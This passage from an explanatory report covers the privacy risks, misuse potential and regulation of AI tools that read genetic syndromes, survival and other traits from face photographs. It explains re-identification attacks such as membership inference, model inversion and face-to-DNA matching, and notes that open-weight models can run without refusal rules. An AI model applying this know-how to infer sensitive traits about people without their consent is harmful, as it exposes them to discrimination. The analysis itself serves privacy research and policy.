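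These findings cast doubt on a common reassurance about Face2Gene. *The Approach to a Child with Dysmorphic Features*, a review for paediatricians, states that nobody can turn the data Face2Gene extracts back into an identifiable photograph. FDNA's promise to keep only "mathematical information" is also less reassuring if that information is an embedding. It would be more reassuring if FDNA kept only a list of syndrome scores, which contains far less detail about the face.

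### Trained networks

A trained network's settings depend on the photographs it was trained on, although it contains none of them. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's picture tries to find out whether it was in the training set. This can work because networks often give higher confidence scores to pictures they were trained on. If a girl's picture was among the training photographs for Kabuki syndrome, she almost certainly has that diagnosis. A high score from the network for the syndrome would be much weaker evidence, since it could come from a chance resemblance.

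In model inversion, an attacker tries to work out from the network what the training faces looked like. Both attacks tend to work better if the network has memorised its training pictures, as DeepGestalt's networks began to do before the developers varied the crops. The risk is therefore plausible for rare disorders, where a network sees a few faces many times. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* names both attacks but doesn't measure how well they work on GestaltMatcher.

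### Training without moving the photographs

The same paper, from September 2025, applies federated learning to GestaltMatcher, so photographs and readable embeddings stay inside each hospital. The central server averages the network settings the hospitals send and returns the result for another round of training.

The settings themselves could expose patients, so the hospitals disguise them with random numbers that the server doesn't know. Suppose one setting is 2, 4 and 6 at three hospitals, so the true average is 4. The first hospital adds 10 and sends 12. The second adds −3 and sends 1. The third subtracts 7, which is the sum of 10 and −3, then adds 9 and sends 8. The server calculates an average of 7. The hospitals know that the extra 9 raised the average by 3, so they subtract 3 and get 4.

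After training, each hospital computes its patients' embeddings and disguises them in a different way, so the server can calculate the cosine distance between any two patients' embeddings without access to the originals. To diagnose a new patient, a hospital sends a disguised embedding, and the server returns the disorders of the closest patients.

The researchers simulated federated training by dividing GMDB among 4, 8 or 16 hospitals. They report that it always kept at least 90% of the accuracy of central training. With eight hospitals and the models averaged after every pass through the data, top-1 accuracy was 49.2% for disorders in the training set and 23.6% for rarer ones. When no two hospitals had patients with the same disorder, these figures fell slightly, to 46.6% and 22.6%.

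The 90% figure almost certainly excludes the runs in which the server averaged the settings only once, at the end. In those runs, top-1 accuracy for the trained disorders was 36.3%, about three quarters of the accuracy with frequent averaging. Hospitals would therefore need to stay in regular contact during training.

The server still has some revealing information, including how similar every pair of patients is and their diagnoses, which are sent undisguised because the researchers don't regard them as private. If a disorder has five known patients worldwide, knowing which hospital treats one of them could make that patient much easier to identify. A very small distance between two records might also show that one patient, or a pair of identical twins, has attended two hospitals.

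The similarities could reveal more if the server's operator cooperated with a dishonest hospital. Together they could work out a patient's embedding from its similarities to hundreds of known faces, much as one can work out a position on a map from its distances to a few known places. The design assumes that nobody cooperates like this and that everyone follows the procedure, which is reasonable for a small group of university hospitals but harder to defend as more institutions join. Every hospital also receives the finished networks undisguised, so it could still attempt membership inference. Even so, the arrangement exposes much less than sending the photographs to a central database.

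### Synthetic faces

Researchers often present synthetic patients as a way to protect privacy. The University of Bonn's *Genetic diagnostics of ultra-rare diseases* shows portraits generated by GestaltGAN and states that they allow no conclusions about individuals. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (Feng, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic faces of children with rare diseases "privacy-preserving" but reports no test of whether the faces resemble real patients.

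Such a test would be useful, given how the synthetic faces were made. Feng and colleagues used faces from RDFace, which has only four or five portraits per condition. Their generating method, DreamBooth, was originally designed to reproduce a particular person or object from a few pictures. They then favoured the synthetic faces whose proportions were closest to those of the real patients.

*FaceKit*'s developers tested whether their generator copied patients. If it did, its faces should lie unusually close to the training photographs. To find out what distance was usual, the developers needed photographs that the generator had never seen, so they trained a second generator on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 patients and held out 957 photographs of 661 other patients. For each held-out photograph, the second generator produced five images of faces with the same disorder. Software detected a face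 in 4,746 of these images.

For each held-out photograph, a recognition network measured the distance to the nearest training photograph of someone with the same disorder. These pairs always show different people, so any close match is a chance resemblance. The developers set a distance threshold that flagged the closest 1% of held-out photographs, then applied it to the synthetic faces. Three recognition networks each flagged six to eight synthetic faces (0.13% to 0.17%), compared with about 47 at a rate of 1%.

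The developers repeated the test with looser thresholds and with LPIPS, a measure of how similar two pictures look overall:

| Held-out photographs flagged | Synthetic faces flagged by ArcFace | By AdaFace | By LVFace | Flagged for visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 0.65% | 0.78% | 0.65% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 2.78% | 3.39% | 3.01% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 6.09% | 7.42% | 6.01% | 15.5% |
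| 20% | 12.73% | 16.01% | 15.40% | 26.4% |

The recognition networks never flagged more synthetic faces than real ones, but the visual measure, LPIPS, did at every threshold from 2% upwards. The developers attribute this to the generator learning the style of the training pictures, such as their lighting and texture. This is plausible, because LPIPS scores barely differ between two photographs of one patient and photographs of two different patients. The result is therefore poor evidence that the generator copies identities. However, it shows that synthetic pictures retain something from the originals, which a person who knew an original well might conceivably notice.

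The identity result is encouraging, but the comparison may have been too easy to pass. The recognition networks could tell synthetic faces from real ones quite reliably as groups. If the way synthetic faces are made puts them further from all real photographs, fewer will fall below the distance threshold, even if some reproduce a patient's features.

A low average can also hide a few bad cases. The six to eight flagged faces might be chance lookalikes or near copies of a patient, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone. The 1% threshold is imprecise because it is based on only about ten held-out photographs.

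Across the 50 disorders, the developers found no link between the number of training patients and how close the synthetic faces came to them, although one would expect the most copying in disorders with few patients. In the four disorders with 13 to 19 training patients, a synthetic face had a 48% to 62% chance, depending on the network, of being closer to the training set than a held-out photograph was. A chance of 50% would mean no difference. The estimates were too uncertain to rule out some copying.

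The developers audited a different generator from the one users can download. They trained the released version on all 4,559 photographs, which left no unseen patients for a comparison. It has the same design and learned from more people, so its results would probably be similar, but this is an inference. The audit also drew faces at random, whereas someone who downloads the generator could search it for a face resembling a particular patient. The developers acknowledge that a stronger attack might find more than theirs did.

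### Matching a face to a genome

Research databases often hold a patient's genetic data without a photograph. If software could match a genome to a face, anyone with a collection of named photographs could try to identify the patient.

Sero, Zaidi and colleagues (2019), in *Facial recognition from DNA using face-to-DNA classifiers*, tested whether three-dimensional photographs of faces could be matched to DNA samples. Their software used the face to estimate traits that can also be read from DNA, such as sex and genetic background. For people of European ancestry, it also used variants at 32 places in the genome associated with face shape. It then combined the estimates into a score for how well a face matched a DNA sample.

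The software accepted 83% of true pairs in a worldwide group and 80% in a European one, but it also accepted 17% and 20% of false pairs. Among 1,000 faces, accepting 17% of false pairs would leave about 170 wrong candidates. When the software ranked the faces, the right one was in the top 1%, or roughly the first three, for 36 of 275 people in the worldwide group and 22 of 296 in the European group.

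Part of this success came from age and body mass index, which Sero and colleagues took from participants' reports because DNA predicts them imperfectly. Without those two traits, the software accepted 78% of true pairs in the worldwide group and 71% in the European group, and it accepted more false pairs in both.

Matching faces to DNA is still difficult with newer software. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *De Novo Reconstruction of 3D Human Facial Images from DNA Sequence*, used data from 9,674 Han Chinese people. Their program ranked the right face in the top 1% of the gallery for 3.3% of people and in the top 10% for 23.3%, where guessing would give 1% and 10%. The program can also draw a face from DNA. Ten volunteers picked the matching real face 76% of the time from five choices and 51% from twenty. If the line-ups mixed men and women, though, getting the sex right would have ruled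 out about half of the choices.

An attacker would more likely have ordinary snapshots. Venkatesaramani, Malin and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images*, found online photographs of 126 people who had published their genetic data. Software estimated four traits from each photograph, and the researchers scored every genome by how probable it made those traits:

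score = log P(sex | genome) + log P(hair colour | genome) + log P(skin colour | genome) + log P(eye colour | genome)

With about ten genomes to choose from, the right one had the highest score for up to 25% of photographs and was among the top five for nearly 80%. With more than 100 genomes, the right one almost never had the highest score and was among the top five for just under 20% of photographs.

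The success rate falls this quickly because four traits can't distinguish many people. Two sexes, four hair colours, three skin tones and three eye colours would give only 72 combinations, and some of those are very common. Dyed hair and poor lighting add errors. The real success rate would be even lower, because Venkatesaramani and colleagues assumed that the right genome was always in the pool, which an attacker usually can't know.

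Matching one genome to another is far easier. According to the New York Genome Center's *Sharing genetic risk scores can unwittingly reveal secrets*, 27 genetic variants were enough to pick out one person among half a million samples. An attacker who can get a DNA sample from the patient, or perhaps from a relative, hardly needs a photograph.

The face-matching studies probably understate the risk for people with a recognisable syndrome, because they tested the general population. Ordinary variants predict very little about a person's nose or mouth, but the deletion that causes Williams syndrome predicts much more. The syndrome affects roughly one person in 10,000. In a town of 20,000, an attacker with a genome containing the deletion would be looking for about two residents, and the person's sex might be enough to tell them apart.

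## Reading health and genetic traits from faces outside medicine

An employer could run a job applicant's face through diagnostic software with only a photograph, whereas a genetic test would require a DNA sample. Many applicants have already put photographs of themselves online, and they might never find out that an employer had analyzed one.

Gurovich and colleagues warned about this in the 2019 journal version of their DeepGestalt paper, noting that facial images are much easier to obtain than genomic data. According to a CNN report on WRAL TechWire, they feared that employers and "payers", such as health insurers, could analyse the images and discriminate against people with existing or developing medical problems. Proffitt (2019), in *Next-Gen Phenotyping Through AI Beats Clinician Diagnoses*, quotes the safeguard they suggested, a "digital footprint" that blockchain technology would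 add to apps using DeepGestalt. A blockchain is a record with copies in many places, which makes old entries hard to alter unnoticed. If every analysis left an entry, an investigator could see who had used the software and when.

Such a record might deter a doctor from looking up a neighbour's child in Face2Gene. It would not affect a company that trained its own software, because that software would leave no entries in it. Someone would also have to read the record. A permanent list of people whose faces doctors had analysed would itself be sensitive.

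The seriousness of the danger depends on what software can really read from a face, which varies a great deal from trait to trait.

### Genetic syndromes

The evidence is strongest for syndromes that give the face a distinctive overall appearance. In these syndromes, the genetic change affects how the face develops, a laboratory can confirm the diagnosis, and several independent groups have built software that recognises the condition. Casual pictures are good enough for this software. Ferry and colleagues took most of their pictures of the eight main syndromes from support-group pages and awareness events, with uncontrolled pose and lighting.

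The software also analyzed a portrait of Abraham Lincoln, who may have had Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder that tends to make people tall and long-limbed. It ranked Marfan syndrome seventh out of 90. Nobody has confirmed that Lincoln had it, so the result isn't evidence of accuracy, but it shows how easily the method can be used on people who never agreed to be examined.

Syndromes are harder to identify in strangers than in patients, because most strangers don't have one. DeepGestalt's lead author told The Register that predicting whether a patient has a disorder at all was outside the scope of the work (*Y'know how you might look at someone and can't help but wonder*, 2019). An employer would first need a screening program, such as FDNA's D-Score or the tool from Children's National Hospital in Washington. The hospital's *Machine learning tool detects the risk of genetic syndromes*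 recommends its tool for remote evaluation, to help families who live far from a specialist, but a program that works remotely can also be used without the person's cooperation.

### Survival and biological age

A face can also carry information about how long a cancer patient is likely to live. In October 2026, researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham published a paper on FAHR-Face, a system that estimates age and survival from a photograph. Haugg, Lee and colleagues trained the system in two stages, which they describe in the paper's 2025 preprint, *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*.

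In the first stage, a network trained on more than 40 million unlabelled photographs from a collection made for face recognition research. The software hid patches of each photograph, and the network learned to fill them in, which required learning how the parts of a face fit together. This produced a foundation model, a general network that developers can adapt to many tasks.

In the second stage, the researchers adapted the model to two tasks. They trained FAHR-FaceAge to estimate age, using 749,935 public photographs of people whose age was known. They trained FAHR-FaceSurvival to rank patients by survival, using 34,389 photographs of people who had received radiotherapy at Harvard's hospitals, nearly all of them for cancer. An ethics board waived the need for these patients' consent.

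The researchers tested FAHR-FaceSurvival on 3,822 other patients from the same hospitals. The model's C-index was 0.72, meaning that in about 72% of pairs of patients, the one who died sooner had the higher risk score. Random guessing would give 0.5. More than half of the patients with risk scores above 0.9 died within 90 days, compared with 2% of those with scores below 0.1.

Doctors and insurers already know some of what the score reflects, such as the patient's age. Each 0.1 increase in the score went with a 32% higher death rate, or 17% after the researchers allowed for age, sex, cancer type, treatment and several other factors. In a second group of 4,892 patients in Maastricht, the increase was only about 9%, although the researchers allowed for fewer factors. So the face adds some information, but how much seems to depend on the hospital.

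FAHR-FaceAge uses the gap between how old people look and how old they are. Patients who looked at least five years older than their age had a 21% higher death rate than the others, after similar adjustments. It builds on an earlier program, *FaceAge*, which was trained on 58,851 healthy people and tested on 6,196 cancer patients. Those patients looked about five years older than they were, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *AI Tool Uses Face Photos to Estimate Biological Age*. The program predicted the short-term survival of patients receiving palliative radiotherapy better than clinicians did. A follow-up study, described in Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026), linked slower facial ageing during treatment to better survival.

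FAHR-FaceAge's estimate means little for one healthy person, because on photographs of presumably healthy people it was wrong about their age by 5.1 years on average. An estimate five years too high is therefore an ordinary error. The software also judged 33% of the Harvard patients but 47% of the Maastricht patients to look at least five years older than they were. The Maastricht patients may have been sicker, but different cameras or lighting could have had the same effect. An insurer who applied one cut-off to selfies from thousands of different phones could not tell these explanations apart.

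The survival results come from patients at cancer clinics, and 88% of those in the Harvard test were white. Haugg and colleagues list the focus on cancer and the mainly Western hospitals as limitations. A program that detects signs of advanced cancer may be useless on the faces of healthy people applying for life insurance.

Smoking, heavy drinking and drug use were also linked to looking older for one's age. Current smokers looked older for their age than former smokers, who looked older than people who had never smoked. These are differences between group averages, and sun, illness or family resemblance can also make people look old for their age. An employer who treated an older-looking face as a sign of drinking would therefore often be wrong.

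### When the software reads something other than biology

A network learns whatever separates the two groups of photographs it is trained on, and this may have nothing to do with the condition. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer*, collected photographs of cancer patients and took comparison photographs from MegaAge, a public dataset of faces. They sensibly matched the groups by age and sex and removed the background, but the cameras, lighting and file compression could still differ between the two sources. If they did, a network could separate the groups without learning anything about cancer.

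A high score on held-out photographs doesn't rule this out, because the test photographs usually come from the same two sources. To check for it, researchers need photographs of both groups taken in the same place with the same equipment, or a test at a new hospital. The evidence for FAHR-FaceSurvival is stronger on this point, because it compares cancer patients with one another and kept some of its accuracy in Maastricht.

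Software can expose a person's trait even when it relies on a cue that isn't biological. If it detects the trait from how people present themselves, it may work on the pictures they post online. Software that detects an illness from hospital lighting, however, fails on holiday pictures because they lack that lighting.

### Sexual orientation

The dispute over sexual orientation depends on this difference. *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Kosinski and Wang, 2018) analysed 35,326 pictures from public profiles on an American dating website. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the software picked out the gay man 81% of the time, and the equivalent figure for women was 74%. People shown the same kind of pictures were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. The researchers took the results as support for a theory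 that hormones before birth influence both face shape and sexual orientation.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected to this explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They noticed superficial differences between the study's composite faces, such as what seemed to be eyeshadow on the average straight woman. They also suggested that the groups might hold the camera at different angles. A camera held low makes the jaw look larger, so even a program that measures only the outline of the face could be detecting how people take selfies.

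Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 other pictures from dating websites. The software was right 68% of the time for men and 77% for women. Leuner then blurred the faces so heavily that little more than brightness and colour remained. A program trained on these pictures was still right 63% of the time for men and 72% for women.

The result with blurred pictures shows that superficial signs are enough for a program to do almost as well as with sharp ones, but a program that sees a sharp picture may also use facial structure. The Register (2019) therefore went too far in concluding that the networks were picking up superficial signs instead of facial structure. Leuner also found no link between head angle and sexual orientation in these pictures, which counts against one of the proposed shortcuts. Leuner concluded that the study leaves open how much of the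 result comes from the shape of the face and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle. Kosinski and Wang list this study and another from 2022 as successful replications. Leuner's study replicates their finding that the software can separate the groups, but not their explanation.

All these people were on dating websites, where they had stated whom they wanted to meet and chosen a picture with that in mind. A man who hides his orientation may avoid the signals that the software learned. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the software could infer his orientation from a passport photograph.

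The figure of 81% also sounds more useful than it is. If the scores of gay and straight men follow normal distributions with equal spread, it corresponds to classifying about 73% of each group correctly. Among 10,000 men, 5% of them gay, such a program would flag about 366 gay men and 2,540 straight men, so about seven out of eight flags would be wrong. Police in a country that imprisons gay men might use it anyway, which would endanger the straight men it flagged as well as the gay men.

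### Autism, mental health and personality

The case for detecting autism from a photograph is much weaker than for Williams syndrome. Ferry and colleagues mention earlier research that used three-dimensional cameras to measure facial shape in autism and schizophrenia. Small average differences between groups are not necessarily enough to diagnose a child. Some autistic children have a genetic syndrome with recognisable features, such as fragile X, but most don't, and doctors diagnose autism from behaviour and development.

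Shortcuts are a particular problem in this research. Suppose a developer takes pictures of autistic children from support-group pages and pictures of other children from a stock photography website. The second group will include many child models smiling at the camera. A program could separate the groups by expression and by how professional the photos look, and still score well on a test made from the same websites. It could then flag a shy child as autistic because the child looked away in a school photo.

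Personality is harder still to infer from a face because no laboratory test can check the answer, so developers have to rely on questionnaires or other people's impressions. A network trained on impressions learns which faces people *think* look honest, and its output makes their prejudice look like a measurement. Attempts to read character from faces predate AI. In the 1870s Francis Galton, who later coined the word "eugenics", overlaid portraits of convicts to look for a criminal type.

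The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* (2018) describes a report by AI Now, a research institute in New York, that expressed alarm at software whose developers claimed it could detect personality, inner feelings, mental health and "worker engagement" from pictures or video of faces. Such software can do harm even when it is inaccurate. An applicant rejected because a program judged her unstable from her face loses the job whether or not the program can measure stability.

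### Ethnicity

Misuse outside medicine is already documented. Buolamwini (2019), a computer scientist known for testing face software for bias, told a committee of the US Congress about "explicit minority profiling in China". The New York Times had reported in April 2019 that police in several Chinese cities used face recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by their appearance and keep records of their movements.

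Such a system searches for members of a group without needing anyone's name or an earlier photograph of them, so staying out of the police database gives no protection. It will inevitably make mistakes, because ethnic groups overlap in appearance and many people have mixed ancestry. The police can tolerate these mistakes because an officer can check identity papers after a match, but the people who get stopped suffer the consequences.

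### Scanning 10,000 people

Suppose an insurer scans the profile pictures of 10,000 adults, 10 of whom have a genetic syndrome, with a program as accurate as the one from Children's National Hospital. That program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 86% in children, and it would probably be less accurate on adults' profile pictures.

| Result of the scan | People | With a syndrome | Share with a syndrome |
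|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,408 | 9 | 0.64% |
| Not flagged | 8,592 | 1 | 0.01% |

The program finds 9 of the 10 affected people and wrongly flags about 1,400 others, so its positive predictive value is well below 1%. Its specificity would have to be about 99.9% for half of the flags to be right. A flag is therefore very weak evidence that a particular person has a syndrome.

An insurer can profit from the program's flags without knowing which flagged people have a syndrome, because its profit depends on average costs across its customers. A flagged person is about 55 times as likely to have a syndrome as someone the program didn't flag. Suppose each affected customer costs the insurer an extra $50,000 a year and each healthy customer brings in a profit of $200. If the insurer rejects everyone the program flags, it avoids $450,000 in costs and gives up about $280,000 in profit. It gains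 about $170,000, even though more than 99% of the people it rejected were healthy.

With these costs, the scan pays off as long as the profit on a healthy customer is below about $320. The insurer would gain less from it if it could ask applicants about their health, or if rejected customers complained loudly enough. This example is only an illustration, but it shows why low accuracy does little to protect applicants. An employer with 200 applicants for one job similarly loses almost nothing by rejecting a good candidate when plenty of others remain.

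The mistakes would also fall repeatedly on the same people. A program that misreads a woman's face once will probably misread it again, so if ten employers bought the same program, all ten might turn her down. People from ancestry groups that the developers neglected would be at particular risk. The Singapore study, where European reference ranges made ordinary Chinese faces look unusual, shows how this could happen.

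### Who has done it and who might

Governments have already used faces to sort people by ethnicity. They have also used face recognition for public health, as in the article by Su and colleagues on China's response to COVID-19, which Machado and colleagues include in their review. It is conjecture that a government would look for genetic syndromes in faces, but one that wanted to would have an advantage over everyone else, because it already holds passport and identity photographs of most adults, all in a standard pose.

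Vendors have offered employers software claimed to read workers' moods and engagement. The review by Machado and colleagues also covers research on monitoring workers' health by video. In one of the reviewed articles, Ferreira and colleagues insist that such monitoring should support employees, not evaluate them, but an employer who owns the recordings could easily use them for evaluation. The use of faces to screen job applicants for genetic disorders has so far only been predicted.

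The same is true of insurers, who have the clearest financial motive. The 2019 warning described what they could do but gave no example of an insurer that had done it. Insurers also have less to gain in countries where everyone pays the same premium.

FDNA already promotes its health checker to school nurses, and a private school could use the result to turn away a child it expected to need expensive support. There is no documented case of this, and a child's behaviour in an admission interview would probably influence the school more than a face score.

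Private individuals need the least organisation to use these tools on other people. Mass General Brigham's *AI facial health recognition tools help physicians assess age and survival risk* (2026) invites the public to a study website where volunteers upload a photograph of their face and receive a FaceAge result. The study is a reasonable way to collect more varied data, but unless such a website checks whose face is in the picture, people can use it to examine others. A journalist could upload a picture of an elderly candidate before an election, and the result would make headlines even though it might be mostly noise.

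### The reply that syndromes are visible anyway

Strangers recognise Down syndrome on sight, so employers who want to discriminate against people with it don't need software. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of other syndromes with distinctive facial features. On this view, software reveals little that people can't already see, and a small extra risk can't outweigh a diagnosis that a family has sought for years.

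The reply is largely right about the syndromes that software recognises best. The screening program that Pantel and colleagues built found everyone with Williams syndrome but missed most people with Klinefelter syndrome. It was therefore much more reliable for people who already stand out than for those who could otherwise have kept their condition private. For now, the software's weakness at detecting less visible conditions limits the added danger more than any safeguard does.

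A stranger may notice that a woman with Williams syndrome has a distinctive face, but few people outside genetics could connect it to a syndrome that often affects the heart and the ability to learn. Software would let anyone make that connection, and it could suggest a diagnosis that the woman herself has never received. Unlike a glance in the street, a scan can also put a label in a file that other companies buy.

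The benefits to patients are real and may grow. Hallowell and colleagues mention that photographs might be used to monitor treatment, which would spare patients more invasive tests. But patients get these benefits when a family asks a clinic for help, so the benefits don't justify letting an employer analyse an applicant's picture. They are a reason to avoid safeguards that would make the software harder to use in clinics, especially in places without a geneticist.

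Families also differ in how much they gain from a diagnosis. In Holland Bloorview's *Why new face scanning genetics app worries me*, the mother of a boy with a genetic condition recalls a paediatrician's warning that a diagnosis probably wouldn't change his treatment. She remembers medical pictures of people who were often naked and looked afraid, with their eyes blacked out, and she asks what Face2Gene and its users will do to promote the "humanity and beauty" of people with craniofacial syndromes. Software that presents a face as a set of abnormalities can affect how people see her son even if everyone uses it as intended and no employer or insurer is involved.

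### Restricting access

Developers can keep a trained model on their own servers, as FDNA does with DeepGestalt, or publish it for anyone to download. Haugg and colleagues planned to release the trained networks for the general FAHR-Face model and FAHR-FaceAge. They also planned to publish the code that trains the survival model, but did not list the trained model itself for release.

Holding back the survival model is sensible, but the general model may matter more. When the researchers trained a survival network on the patients' photographs without the 40 million other faces, its C-index was 0.66 instead of 0.72. They present using the other faces as a way to get good results from small medical datasets. An insurer with a modest collection of customers' photographs and claims could use the general model in the same way. Other hospitals could too, which is the best reason to publish the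 general model.

Labelled photographs of patients are harder to get than code. Ferry and colleagues made their code public in 2014 but required researchers to apply to a committee for the pictures, and GestaltMatcher has a similar arrangement. Restricting access to photographs works well for very rare disorders, since almost nobody outside GMDB and FDNA has enough pictures to train on. It gives little protection to people with better-known syndromes, because anyone can collect pictures from public websites, as Ferry's team did when they found 199 usable pictures of people with Down syndrome and 232 of people with Williams syndrome.

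FDNA restricts Face2Gene to healthcare professionals. Checking credentials keeps out people such as an insurer's marketing staff, but a doctor can still upload a picture of someone who isn't a patient. A daily upload limit would help against mass scanning, because a clinic sees a few new patients a day, while scanning job applicants needs thousands of analyses. A log that the hospital reviews is more useful than a limit against a single improper search. An ordinary database would work as well as a blockchain for keeping that log.

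General-purpose chatbots could reach far more people than any medical app. Their developers can train them to refuse requests to infer sensitive traits from a photograph of a person, and OpenAI reported in 2023 that the first version of GPT-4 to accept pictures would refuse most of them. Such rules apply only to the company's own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Gemma or Qwen and run it without those rules. The open-weight models that Song and colleagues tested made almost no use of the patient's face. This protected people's genetic privacy, but the models could still give someone a false label.

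A blanket refusal would also turn away people with reasonable questions, such as a mother who uploads a picture of her own baby and asks whether the wide-set eyes mean anything. A chatbot can't verify that the baby is hers, but it could explain what wide-set eyes can mean, say that they are usually harmless and suggest that she ask a paediatrician, without naming a syndrome for that face. Someone snooping on another person's baby would learn almost nothing from that answer.

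## How the diagnostic tools are regulated as medical products

Regulators can make a developer prove that diagnostic software works, but only if the software is legally a medical device. In the United States and Europe, this depends mainly on what the software is for. A retinal scanner that unlocks a door is not a medical device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software that examined the same retina for disease would be one.

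### "Decision support" and "not a diagnosis"

The American definition of a medical device covers software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", as quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. FDNA says on its website that Face2Gene is an informational tool that "does not provide a diagnosis", and that doctors must not base a clinical decision on it alone. But on its product page, *Face2Gene*, the company promises "more accurate diagnoses in less time". FDNA also says the software ranks matching syndromes to help doctors build a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions they are considering.

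A disclaimer can't override claims like these. American regulators infer a product's intended use from its advertising and design as well as its label, and European law explicitly includes promotional material when determining intended use. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a legal bulletin, warns that marketing claims or references to a disease can bring even low-risk software under FDA oversight.

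In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from device law, so "decision support" is a more useful label there than "not a diagnosis". The European Union has no such exemption, and software that informs a diagnostic decision normally falls into at least the second-lowest of its four risk classes.

### The American exemption and the patient's photograph

Congress created the exemption in December 2016. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

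1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

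Face2Gene probably meets the third condition, because the FDA accepts a ranked list of options as a recommendation. It fails the first condition if a photograph of a face counts as a medical image.

The FDA counts a picture as a medical image if it was taken for a medical purpose or if software analyses it for one. This covers both a portrait taken in a genetics clinic and a holiday snapshot uploaded by a doctor. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that gives "a prioritized list of possible diagnoses" based on the size, shape or appearance of an abnormality in an image. That description fits a ranked list of syndromes, though the FDA may have had tumours or skin lesions in mind.

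Whether a program is regulated as a device can therefore depend on how it obtains a clinical feature. If a geneticist looks at a child and types "widely spaced eyes" into a program that ranks disorders from HPO terms, the program may be exempt. A clinical product that measured the eyes in a photograph, as FaceKit does, would be a device, because the FDA counts measuring a medical image as analysis. A clinical version of PEDIA would fail the first condition for two reasons, because it analyzes both a photograph and a list of the patient's genetic variants, which the FDA treats as a pattern.

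These programs would have trouble meeting the fourth condition even without the rule on images. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, which data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also wants doctors to understand how the program applied its logic to the individual patient. That would be difficult with GestaltMatcher, because doctors can't tell from its embeddings why two faces match.

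The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The revision mostly relaxed the rules for software that works from information in the patient's record. For example, if only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against an otherwise exempt program just because it gives a single recommendation. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concludes that the revision isn't a fundamental shift towards deregulation. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute says software that analyses images directly is still a device.

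The guidance isn't legally binding, so a company could argue in court for a different reading of the exemption. But it would have difficulty arguing that software whose main input is a photograph of a patient doesn't analyse a medical image.

### Face2Gene's status in the United States

FDNA states in an undated file about its products, written for AI systems, that it "does not hold confirmed FDA clearance for Face2Gene" and that nobody has publicly confirmed the app's status as a software device. This wording is odd, since a company would know whether the FDA had cleared its main product. It probably means that the FDA has not cleared Face2Gene, though the agency's public device databases are the authority on any later decision.

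Face2Gene may be legal even though it lacks FDA clearance. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually need clearance, which requires them to show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. But many low-risk devices need no review before sale, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some software. FDNA may rely on one of these exceptions, or it may consider Face2Gene a reference tool that device law doesn't cover, though that view would be hard to reconcile with the current guidance.

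Doctors therefore can't assume the FDA has checked FDNA's accuracy figures. Face2Gene is used in thousands of medical centres and appears in many scientific publications, but neither fact shows that a regulator has examined the version now on doctors' phones.

Medical Device Network reports that DentalMonitoring, which makes software that analyses ordinary photographs to follow orthodontic treatment remotely, has both an American authorisation and a European certificate. Its developers had an easier task than developers of tools for diagnosing genetic syndromes, because crooked teeth are common and a clinical study can recruit patients quickly.

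### Software for parents

The exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. The FDA considers software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers a device. Under a separate policy, however, it doesn't enforce its device rules against some low-risk products, such as apps that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor.

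Like such an app, the Family Health Checker asks parents about symptoms, and FDNA states that it does not diagnose conditions. But it also analyses the child's photograph for features "that may otherwise be hard to notice". Parents can't check whether the software has correctly found an unusual facial feature, although they can check whether a checklist mentions the right symptom. This is a good reason to regulate the app more strictly than a checklist, and arguably more strictly than Face2Gene, whose users are trained to question its results.

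FDNA describes the app as a "digital front door", which some health systems use to triage patients before a visit. This strengthens the case, because if a hospital uses the result to decide which child sees a specialist first, a false negative could delay care even though nobody has called the result a diagnosis.

### Device classes in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, prediction or prognosis, among other medical purposes. A rule written for software then sorts programs that inform diagnostic or treatment decisions by the harm a wrong decision could cause:

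| Class | Worst likely result of a wrong decision | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| IIa | Less serious than the results below | Notified body |
| IIb | Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | Notified body |
| III | Death or irreversible deterioration | Notified body, with the strictest review |

Most other software belongs to class I, and its maker can certify it without outside review. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to inspect devices and their makers. If a device passes, its maker can add the CE mark needed to sell it in the EU.

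Software that suggests syndromes would probably belong to class IIa, like DentalMonitoring's product. A maker could defend that class by arguing that a genetic test will reveal a wrong suggestion before anyone acts on it. A notified body might favour class IIb because a missed diagnosis of Williams syndrome could leave a narrowed aorta untreated.

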